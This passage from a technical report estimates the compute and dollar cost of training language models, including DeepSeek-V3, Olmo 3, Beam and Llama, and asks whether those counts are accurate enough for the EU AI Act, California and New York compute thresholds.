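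The $2 rate is an assumption, and market prices vary widely. One-year H100 rentals rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply*. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* also reports a 40% rise, which it links to a jump in demand for AI services. In mid-October 2026, an index of actual transactions put the price at $2.74, while the median of 36 advertised offers was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Amazon Web Services charged $5.97 for prepaid blocks of time and $6.88 on demand, according to an IntuitionLabs price survey.

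The table applies these prices to DeepSeek-V3's GPU-hours. The H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 but slower links between chips, so the table illustrates the spread and doesn't estimate what DeepSeek paid.

| Basis of the price | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's capital cost | $1.14 | $3.2 million |
| One-year rental, October 2025 | $1.70 | $4.7 million |
| Owner's capital and running costs | $1.71–2.28 | $4.8–6.4 million |
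| DeepSeek's assumption | $2.00 | $5.6 million |
| One-year rental, March 2026 | $2.35 | $6.6 million |
| Transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $7.6 million |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $9.8 million |
| AWS, prepaid | $5.97 | $16.6 million |
| AWS, on demand | $6.88 | $19.2 million |

The highest cost is six times the lowest, for the same model, tokens and GPU-hours.

### What an owner pays

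The owner's prices in the table come from *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics*, which assumes $10,000 per GPU per year, mostly to recover the purchase price. It says that full operating costs may add 50% to 100%, but doesn't divide them among electricity, networking and staff. An owner also pays for hours when the chips do nothing:

price per useful hour = yearly cost / (8,760 × share of hours in use)

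The $1.14 assumes that the chips are busy all year. If they are busy 70% of the time, it rises to $1.63.

The same paper estimates that DeepSeek-V3 cost $2.9 million to train, and attributes the gap from the published figure to the lower price it assumes per GPU-hour. But it counts a multiply-add as one FLOP, while chip makers count it as two. If its assumed speed of 300 trillion FLOP/s follows the chip makers' convention, the estimate should double to about $5.8 million and 5 million GPU-hours. That cost would be close to DeepSeek's figure, but only because an overestimate of the hours would offset the low price.

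A rental price normally covers the provider's buildings, network and technicians, but not the developer's own researchers. The operation count doesn't help predict what those researchers cost. A hypothetical team of 50 people costing $200,000 each for a year would add $10 million, nearly twice DeepSeek's published total.

### Energy

Electricity is a small part of the price of training. Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, measured GPU power several times a second while the Allen Institute for AI developed Olmo 3. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model took 1.05 million H100-hours at about 650 watts per GPU. They multiplied the GPU energy by 1.74 to account for the rest of the computing equipment and by 1.2 to account for the data centre's cooling and other overheads, for a total of 1,423 megawatt-hours.

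At an assumed 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, that electricity costs about $114,000, or 5% of the cost of renting the GPUs at $2 an hour. The energy total depends heavily on the overheads, which are estimates. With the overheads of 30% and 8% that the small quantisation study used, the same GPU measurements would give about 960 megawatt-hours.

### Cheaper operations in shorter formats

Two runs with equal FLOP counts can cost different amounts because operations on shorter numbers take less time. A circuit that multiplies 8-bit numbers is smaller than one for 16-bit numbers, so a chip can fit more of them and do more multiplications at once.

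At the rental prices Luo and colleagues reported, 10²⁴ FLOP at peak speed in 16 bits would cost $1.59 million on an A100 and $1.12 million on an H200. In 8 bits, the H200 cost would be $0.56 million.

Real runs save less because only some of the work can use the shorter format. If a share s of a 16-bit run's time goes to matrix products that can run twice as fast in 8 bits, switching them to 8 bits cuts the total time by a fraction s/2. With s at 60%, a run of a million GPU-hours would take 700,000, which saves $600,000 at $2 per GPU-hour.

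The choice of peak throughput changes a dollar estimate as much as it changes an estimate in GPU-hours. At 30% utilisation and $2 per GPU-hour, DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would cost $6.2 million using the 16-bit peak and $3.1 million using the 8-bit peak. The published figure is $5.3 million.

Developers sometimes need longer number formats too. Reflection ran Beam's output head in 16 bits during pretraining but in 32 bits during reinforcement learning, to reduce mismatches between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it. The longer format leaves the FLOP count unchanged but slows each of the head's operations.

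### Counting reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores each attempt (a rollout), and the trainer makes successful behaviour more likely. Each token the model generates takes a forward pass, or 2N FLOP, where N is the number of active parameters. Each token it trains on takes 6N. Any other model that reads the rollouts adds its own forward pass:

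FLOP = 2N × (generated + new input tokens) + 6N × trained tokens + 2M × tokens read by a model of M parameters

The last term appears once for each reference, reward or judge model. If the model trains once on every generated token and one reference model of the same size scores each of those tokens, the total is the 10N per token from the first section, plus the compute for the input tokens.

Input tokens matter when the model uses tools, because every tool result is new text to process. The *Beam Model Technical Report* states that during much of Beam's run, the model processed more new input tokens than it generated, even though the software reused stored keys and values for more than 94% of the input. After each weight update, the model also had to reprocess a rollout's earlier text when that rollout reached its next turn. A count based only on the tokens that reach the trainer would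 miss this work, as well as the rollouts that Reflection discarded for taking too long.

Morrison and colleagues' figures for Think, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, let us compare the count with GPU-hours. Think's trainer processed about 18.7 billion tokens. The table is based on the assumption that the model generated each token once, and it omits the attention core and discarded rollouts, so the true utilisation in reinforcement learning was somewhat higher.

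| Olmo 3 32B Think | FLOP | H100-hours | Implied utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.15 × 10²⁴ | 1,050,287 | 31% |
| Reinforcement learning, training | 3.6 × 10²¹ | 27,400 | 3.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, generation | 1.2 × 10²¹ | 68,500 | 0.5% |

Generation accounts for a quarter of the reinforcement-learning FLOP but 71% of the GPU-hours. A planner who applied the 31% from pretraining to the whole stage would have budgeted about 4,400 GPU-hours, but the stage took 95,900.

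The overall utilisation of 1.4% is also low compared with what outside analysts assume. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) gives 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in its main text and 1% to 10% in its appendix. Using the wrong range could change a cost estimate by a factor of several.

### Why generation leaves the chip waiting for memory

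In training, the chip loads a weight matrix once and applies it to thousands of tokens. In generation, each rollout produces one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. The chip must read all the active weights at every step, and each read serves only the rollouts in the same batch. It must also read each rollout's stored keys and values separately.

Llama 3.1 8B stores 131 kilobytes of keys and values per token, so a rollout of 32,768 tokens needs 4.3 GB. With the weights loaded, an 80 GB H100 has room for about 14 such rollouts. Generating one more token for each takes about 450 billion FLOP and 75 GB of memory reads, or 6 FLOP per byte. The H100 needs 295 FLOP per byte to reach its peak speed, so memory bandwidth would limit it to about 2% of that peak. Shorter rollouts get closer to the peak because more of them fit in memory.

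### Waiting for the slowest rollout

Rollouts also differ greatly in how long they take. In Beam's main reinforcement-learning run, the median rollout took about 12 minutes, and roughly 2% took more than an hour. About one training step in five included a rollout that had taken more than six hours.

If the trainer waited for a complete batch before each update, most chips would be idle while the last rollouts finished. Long waits would be routine, because if 2% of rollouts take over an hour, a batch of 200 independent rollouts has a 98% chance of containing at least one that long.

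Reflection avoided this by running generation and training at the same time. The generating chips loaded new weights after every update and continued their unfinished rollouts, so the tokens in a batch came from weights that were on average five versions behind the trainer's. Olmo 3's software also ran the two asynchronously, but its trainer GPUs still spent about 75% of their time waiting for rollouts. They drew only 130 to 220 watts, compared with about 600 for the generating GPUs. The lower draw saves electricity but doesn't reduce the cost of renting the GPUs.

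Developers can give generation more chips. At its largest, Beam's system had 8,576 GPUs for generation and 1,920 for training. If all of them ran for the full four weeks, the run took about 7.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice the 3.2 million used for pretraining. This is an upper limit because Reflection changed the number of GPUs during the run. The GPU-hour figure excludes the machines that ran the model's code, which filled more than 20 clusters. In DeepSeek-V3's accounts from 2024, all of post-training took 0.2% of the GPU-hours.

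### Distillation and synthetic data

Distillation trains a student model on the output of a stronger teacher. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* counts, for each token,

2 × teacher parameters + 6 × student parameters

The paper estimates that distilling the 685-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 into an 8-billion-parameter student takes 8.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, 97% of it for the teacher. It concludes that distillation is more than 2,000 times as efficient as training an ordinary 8-billion-parameter model.

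That comparison is misleading because the student started from Qwen3-8B, the same model used in the comparison. With its pretraining included, the student took 0.05% *more* computation than the ordinary model. The comparison also omits the teacher's training, though that can reasonably be spread over everything the teacher is used for.

The estimate for distillation itself is also uncertain. The teacher is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 37 billion parameters per token, and counting only those would lower the total to about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. But the paper's average of 750 tokens per example is a guess. If the teacher's reasoning ran to 10,000 tokens, roughly the average for Olmo 3's rollouts, the total would rise to almost 10²¹ FLOP.

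Beam's developers trained two expert models, then distilled both into a third, which they released. In this final stage, the student generated each rollout and one of the teachers scored it, which takes about 10N FLOPs per token, as in reinforcement learning with a reference model. A count for the released model alone would leave out the training of its two teachers.

Developers also generate text to use in ordinary training. For Olmo 3, this took 4.9 million hours on AMD processors. Morrison and colleagues list these hours separately because the processors are much slower than H100s. Under their energy assumptions, generating the text used about 2.0 gigawatt-hours, slightly more than all the final training runs combined.

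### Experiments and failed runs

The largest omission is usually the work done before the final run. Of the 8.34 million H100-hours used for Olmo 3, 6.85 million (82%) went to experiments, failed runs and other development.

| Stage of Olmo 3 | All GPU-hours | Final runs | Development share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 4.07 million | 1.28 million | 68% |
| Mid-training and data mixing | 2.48 million | 62,000 | 97% |
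| Supervised fine-tuning | 300,000 | 21,000 | 93% |
| Preference optimisation | 67,000 | 1,900 | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.41 million | 115,000 | 92% |

A perfect count of the final pretraining runs would therefore cover 15% of the GPU-hours. At $2 an hour, the final runs at all stages would cost $3.0 million and the whole project $16.7 million. In earlier work on simpler projects, Morrison and colleagues put the development share at about half. They attribute the increase to the number of stages, each of which needs its own experiments.

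How much the count misses also depends on how novel the model is. In *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research*, López-Rauhut, Landrieu and colleagues (2026) analysed the logs of Moshi, a speech model from the French laboratory Kyutai. Total computation was about 6.5 times that of the final training for Moshi's fairly standard language-model backbone, but about 40 times for the main speech model. Of the computation not spent on the backbone, almost 14% went to failed runs and debugging, 11% to ablations and safety analyses, and less than 4% to final training.

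Denain and Wu reached similar results from company finances. They compared each company's research spending on computation with the estimated cost of the final training runs for its released models.

| Project or company | Final runs' share | Total / final runs |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (GPU-hours) | 17.8% | 5.6 |
| Moshi's language-model backbone (GPU-hours) | about 15% | 6.5 |
| Moshi's main model (GPU-hours) | about 2.5% | 40 |
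| OpenAI, 2024 (money) | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax, 2024–25 (money) | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, 2024–25 (money) | 12.3% | 8.1 |

The company figures are rougher than the logs. Total spending comes from stock-market filings for the two Chinese companies and from press reports for OpenAI. The final-run costs are all estimates. OpenAI's comes from an earlier analysis by Epoch AI. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and a pretraining utilisation of 15% to 35%. Applied to DeepSeek-V3's pretraining FLOP, those ranges would give a cost between $4 million and $18 million. One video model accounts for about 40% of MiniMax's estimated training cost, and excluding all of the company's video models lowers its final-run share to 12.2%.

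If DeepSeek split its spending as these three companies did, its research bill would be about $25 million to $58 million, given the $5.6 million run. That is only an illustration, since the companies' totals cover a year of work on many models. Final runs also probably make up a larger share of all the FLOP than of the bill, because experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently, as Denain and Wu note.

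## Are the counts accurate enough for legal compute thresholds?

A count can be less accurate for a legal threshold than for a budget, because it only has to show whether a model is above or below the threshold. Counts are easily accurate enough to do this for most models. Training Llama 3.1 405B took between 3.8 and 4.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, depending on how attention is counted, and that whole range is far above the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵. For models closer to a threshold, the answer can depend on which operations the developer includes and what utilisation it assumes.

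### The European Commission's rules

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies two thresholds under the AI Act:

- Above 10²³ FLOP, a model that generates text, speech, or images or video from text normally counts as a general-purpose model. Its developer has to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.
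- Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced ones and may pose systemic risks. The developer has to notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the line. It also has to evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks.

The Act itself sets the higher figure. The Commission set the lower one, and a model can be an exception in either direction.

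The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU amended the Act in 2026, mainly to postpone rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, mentions no change to the compute thresholds. It says the Commission has not yet requested a technical standard for general-purpose models, so there is no official standard for counting FLOP.

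Developers may estimate operations from the architecture or from GPU time, as long as they judge the true amount to be within 30% of the figure they report. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, a developer can overstate the true amount by up to 43% but understate it by only up to 23%. With the full 30% uncertainty, an estimate shows whether a model is above or below the upper threshold only if the estimate is below 7.7 × 10²⁴ or above 1.43 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

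The European Commission counts every operation equally, whatever the number format. Its rules for the cumulative total, which it compares with the 10²⁵ threshold, are more detailed.

| Developers should include | Developers may leave out |
|---|---|
| Training that updates the model's parameters | Recomputing activations to save memory |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
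| Earlier training of weights merged into the model or used to initialise it | Training the parent model used in distillation |
| Other computation that contributes to the model's capabilities | Evaluations, failed experiments and training reward models |

The law excludes recomputation, so the legal count is model FLOP. A developer who mistakenly reported the hardware FLOP of a run with full recomputation would overstate the count by a third. The excess would be 25% of the reported figure, which is still within the margin.

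The rule on synthetic data can change the total much more. If a model with N parameters generates its own training text and the developer keeps one sample in ten, each token it trains on takes 20N FLOP to generate and 6N to train on, or 26N in total. If the developer makes the text public, the generation no longer counts and the total falls to 6N, although the computation and the resulting model are the same.

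### A size test that almost every model passes

The Commission accepts the 6ND rule for "dense large" language models, with N as the total number of parameters. A footnote defines a model as "large" if its parameter count is significantly larger than one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. This is supposed to ensure that the attention core is negligible.

The test appears to be a garbled version of Kaplan and colleagues' condition, which compares one twelfth of the context length with the model's width rather than its parameter count. Parameter counts are so much larger than widths that using them makes the test almost useless. For a model with 600 million parameters, the parameter count exceeds one twelfth of the context length until the context reaches 7.2 billion tokens. Even if "significantly larger" means ten times larger, the limit is 720 million tokens. At that length,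 the attention core of a model with Qwen3-0.6B's dimensions would need about 69,000 times as many FLOP as the 6ND rule predicts.

A useful test would start from the permitted error. In a classic layer, causal attention increases the matrix arithmetic by a fraction T/(12d), where T is the context length and d is the width. To keep this increase below 30%, the context must be shorter than 3.6 times the width. The limit is about 59,000 tokens for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B and about 3,700 for a model with a width of 1,024.

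The limit matters for one of the eight unnamed models whose compute the Commission estimates in the annex. That model, "Model C", has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens, which fits Qwen3-0.6B. The next table applies the earlier itemised counts for Qwen3-0.6B to 36 trillion tokens.

| Operations counted | Total FLOP | Above 10²³? |
|---|---|---|
| Layers' weight matrices only | 0.95 × 10²³ | No |
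| With the output head (6ND) | 1.29 × 10²³ | Yes |
| With head and causal attention, 2,048 tokens | 1.54 × 10²³ | Yes |
| With head and causal attention, 4,096 tokens | 1.80 × 10²³ | Yes |
| With head and causal attention, 32,768 tokens | 5.35 × 10²³ | Yes |

A developer who used non-embedding parameters, as many scaling studies do, would put this model below the threshold. Using total parameters, as the Commission instructs, correctly puts it above the threshold, because the model's embedding and head share one matrix. But the resulting estimate of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP meets the Commission's own accuracy standard, which is to be within 30% of the itemised count, only if the context is shorter than about 3,100 tokens or a document mask removes enough of the attention.

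The formula also doesn't work for mixture-of-experts models, which is presumably why the Commission limits it to dense ones. For DeepSeek-V3, it would give about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP using total parameters, six times the upper threshold, but 3.3 × 10²⁴ using active parameters, a third of the threshold.

### Model H

"Model H" shows how much an assumed utilisation can matter. The Commission describes it as a language model with 1 billion parameters that took 370,000 hours on H100s, and assumes a utilisation of 50%:

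370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP

The size, hours and chip all match the model card in Meta's *Llama 3.2 1B*. Meta gives that model 1.23 billion parameters and up to 9 trillion training tokens, so the 6ND rule gives

6 × 1.23 × 10⁹ × 9 × 10¹² ≈ 6.6 × 10²² FLOP

If Model H is Llama 3.2 1B, the two permitted methods give estimates that differ by a factor of ten, one above 10²³ FLOP and the other below. Including causal attention at 8,192 tokens raises the lower estimate only to 8.1 × 10²² FLOP.

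The assumed utilisation of 50% is too high, since the highest implied by the nine disclosed runs compared earlier was 35%. But the estimate from reported hours matches the 6ND figure only at 5%, far below any of those runs. Even at the 14% implied for Llama 3.1 8B, the reported hours would correspond to 1.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost three times the 6ND figure. Small models tend to use chips less efficiently, which may explain part of the gap, but the hours may also include work that the formula leaves out.

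Distillation is an obvious candidate. According to NVIDIA's *llama 3.2 3b for Nv IGI SDK*, the training targets included logits (scores for each possible next token) from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. If both teachers had processed all 9 trillion tokens, their forward passes would have taken 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is more than the reported 370,000 GPU-hours could supply even at peak speed.

Meta probably recorded the teachers' time separately, because the model card has a separate column for generating logits, with a dash for the 1B model. Of the 916,000 GPU-hours Meta gives for the whole model family, training the 1B and 3B models accounts for about 830,000, which leaves about 86,000 for other work such as generating logits. Even at peak speed, the teachers could process only about a fifth of the tokens in that time. Low utilisation, perhaps together with repeated or unlisted runs, seems to explain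 the 370,000 hours better than distillation does.

The model's legal status could still depend on whether the teachers' forward passes count towards the total. If they do, the model crosses 10²³ FLOP once both teachers have processed about 215 billion tokens, or 2.4% of the training data.

Meta made the 1B model by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which means removing part of the network and training what was left. It also used Llama 3.1 8B as a parent in distillation. These two roles complicate the count because the Commission includes the earlier training of weights used for initialisation but excludes the training of distillation parents. Including the roughly 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP used to train Llama 3.1 8B would make the 1B model's total about twelve times larger.

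Those two provisions cover the cumulative total for the 10²⁵ threshold, which this model doesn't approach under either reading. For the 10²³ threshold, the Commission counts only computation that directly contributes to parameter updates. It is unclear how that rule applies to inherited weights, and the answer would determine whether this model meets the threshold.

The Commission justifies its threshold of 10²³ FLOP by saying that models with about a billion parameters typically take that much compute to train. An error in its estimate for Model H hardly weakens this argument. The median of the Commission's eight estimates is 1.55 × 10²³, and replacing the Model H figure with the 6ND estimate lowers the median to 1.4 × 10²³.

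### Hardware records or architecture?

In their study for the Joint Research Centre, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware-based method for regulation. It is simple, works for any training technique and reveals less about the model. A regulator could roughly check its result against public information and cloud providers' records, whereas an architecture-based count requires details that developers often keep secret.

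Their condition is that the legal definition should avoid excluding particular techniques, because hardware records can't show what each FLOP was used for. The Commission's definition has several such exclusions. A log of GPU time includes evaluations and the training of reward models unless the developer runs them on separate machines. The method also misses work on hardware the developer doesn't control, such as generating synthetic data that the developer buys from another company.

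An architecture-based count suits the Commission's definition better because it can assign every FLOP to a stage of training. It is also more useful before training starts, when developers have to decide whether to notify, because they know the planned model dimensions and number of tokens but can only forecast utilisation.

Assuming a utilisation rate is especially risky for reinforcement learning. Generating text for Olmo 3 Think took 68,500 H100-hours but only about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. At the Commission's assumed 50% utilisation, those hours would give an estimate of 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. That is about a hundred times too high and enough on its own to cross the lower threshold.

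Using a measured utilisation avoids this problem, but utilisation is usually calculated from an architecture-based count, in which case the hardware method adds no independent evidence. The chips' own operation counters would provide independent evidence, but they also record recomputation, which the law excludes.

Erben and colleagues want developers to report both estimates and suggest using the harmonic mean of the two, which lies closer to the smaller one. For Model H, that would be 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, just above the threshold. But averaging doesn't fix an estimate based on a bad assumption, and when the two differ tenfold, developers need to find the mistake. Across the 23 models for which Erben and colleagues had both estimates, the two typically differed by a factor of 1.4, within the factor of two reported in earlier work. This difference is larger than the 30% margin the Commission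 allows for a single estimate, but both estimates could still be within 30% of a true value that lies between them.

They are less consistent about number formats. Their guidance counts operations equally at every precision, as the Commission does, but they also propose a coefficient of 0.16 instead of 6 for a design with one-bit weights. They got 0.16 by dividing 6 by 38, the ratio of energy per operation in the two designs. Using less energy per operation doesn't reduce the number of operations, so this coefficient would conflict with equal counting.

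Developers' figures are still hard to check, whichever method they use. In an open letter summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. The groups want the EU to build the capacity to verify claims, including those about compute.

### A model near 10²⁵

An outsider could misclassify a model such as Llama 3.1 70B at the upper threshold. Meta reports that training it took about 15 trillion tokens and 7.0 million H100-hours.

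| Method | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|
| 6ND | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| With causal attention, 8,192 tokens | 6.8 × 10²⁴ | No |
| With all-pairs attention, 8,192 tokens | 7.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| GPU-hours at 30% utilisation | 7.5 × 10²⁴ | No |
| GPU-hours at 41% utilisation | 1.02 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| GPU-hours at 50% utilisation | 1.25 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

The 41% is Meta's published utilisation for the 405-billion-parameter model, so someone who knew only the GPU-hours would naturally use it. It gives a count just over the threshold for the smaller model. The architecture-based counts are all below the threshold, and the highest is still below it, at 9.5 × 10²⁴, after adding the Commission's 30% margin. Whether the model crosses the threshold therefore depends on the assumed utilisation and not on how attention is counted. The table covers only pretraining, so extra computation for synthetic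 data or later training could still put the model over.

One European threshold is less sensitive to counting errors because it is a ratio. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If both counts have the same percentage error, it cancels. The company may not know the original figure, though, and long-context fine-tuning adds attention compute that a 6ND count omits.

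### California and New York

The main American thresholds are ten times higher. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

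New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the same 10²⁶ threshold, but its second condition was that the computation cost more than $100 million. The Act also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model at a cost of more than $5 million. The governor signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on amendments that closely follow California's law and replace the $100 million cost test with the $500 million revenue test.

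Dropping the cost test removed a source of uncertainty. At the speed of Llama 3.1 405B's training, 10²⁶ FLOP would take 81 million H100-hours, or $163 million at $2 an hour. A run twice as fast, for example because it did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, would have cost about $81 million and fallen outside the original definition, despite using the same number of operations.

California's definition gives developers more discretion over how to count than the European guidelines do. It explicitly includes integer operations, while the EU's threshold refers only to floating-point ones, but it sets no margin of error and doesn't mention recomputation or synthetic data. If a model needs 8 × 10²⁵ model FLOP and its developer uses full recomputation, the chips execute about 1.07 × 10²⁶ operations. California's wording, which refers to the computing power used in training, could plausibly cover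 that model, but the same threshold under the Commission's counting rules would not.

Erben and colleagues recommend that the EU also move to 10²⁶, because of regulatory capacity rather than measurement error. They want the threshold to capture only the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and expect 10²⁵ to capture too many. Under every count discussed here, Llama 3.1 405B is well above the 10²⁵ threshold and would be well below the new one, but some other model would then be close to the new threshold.
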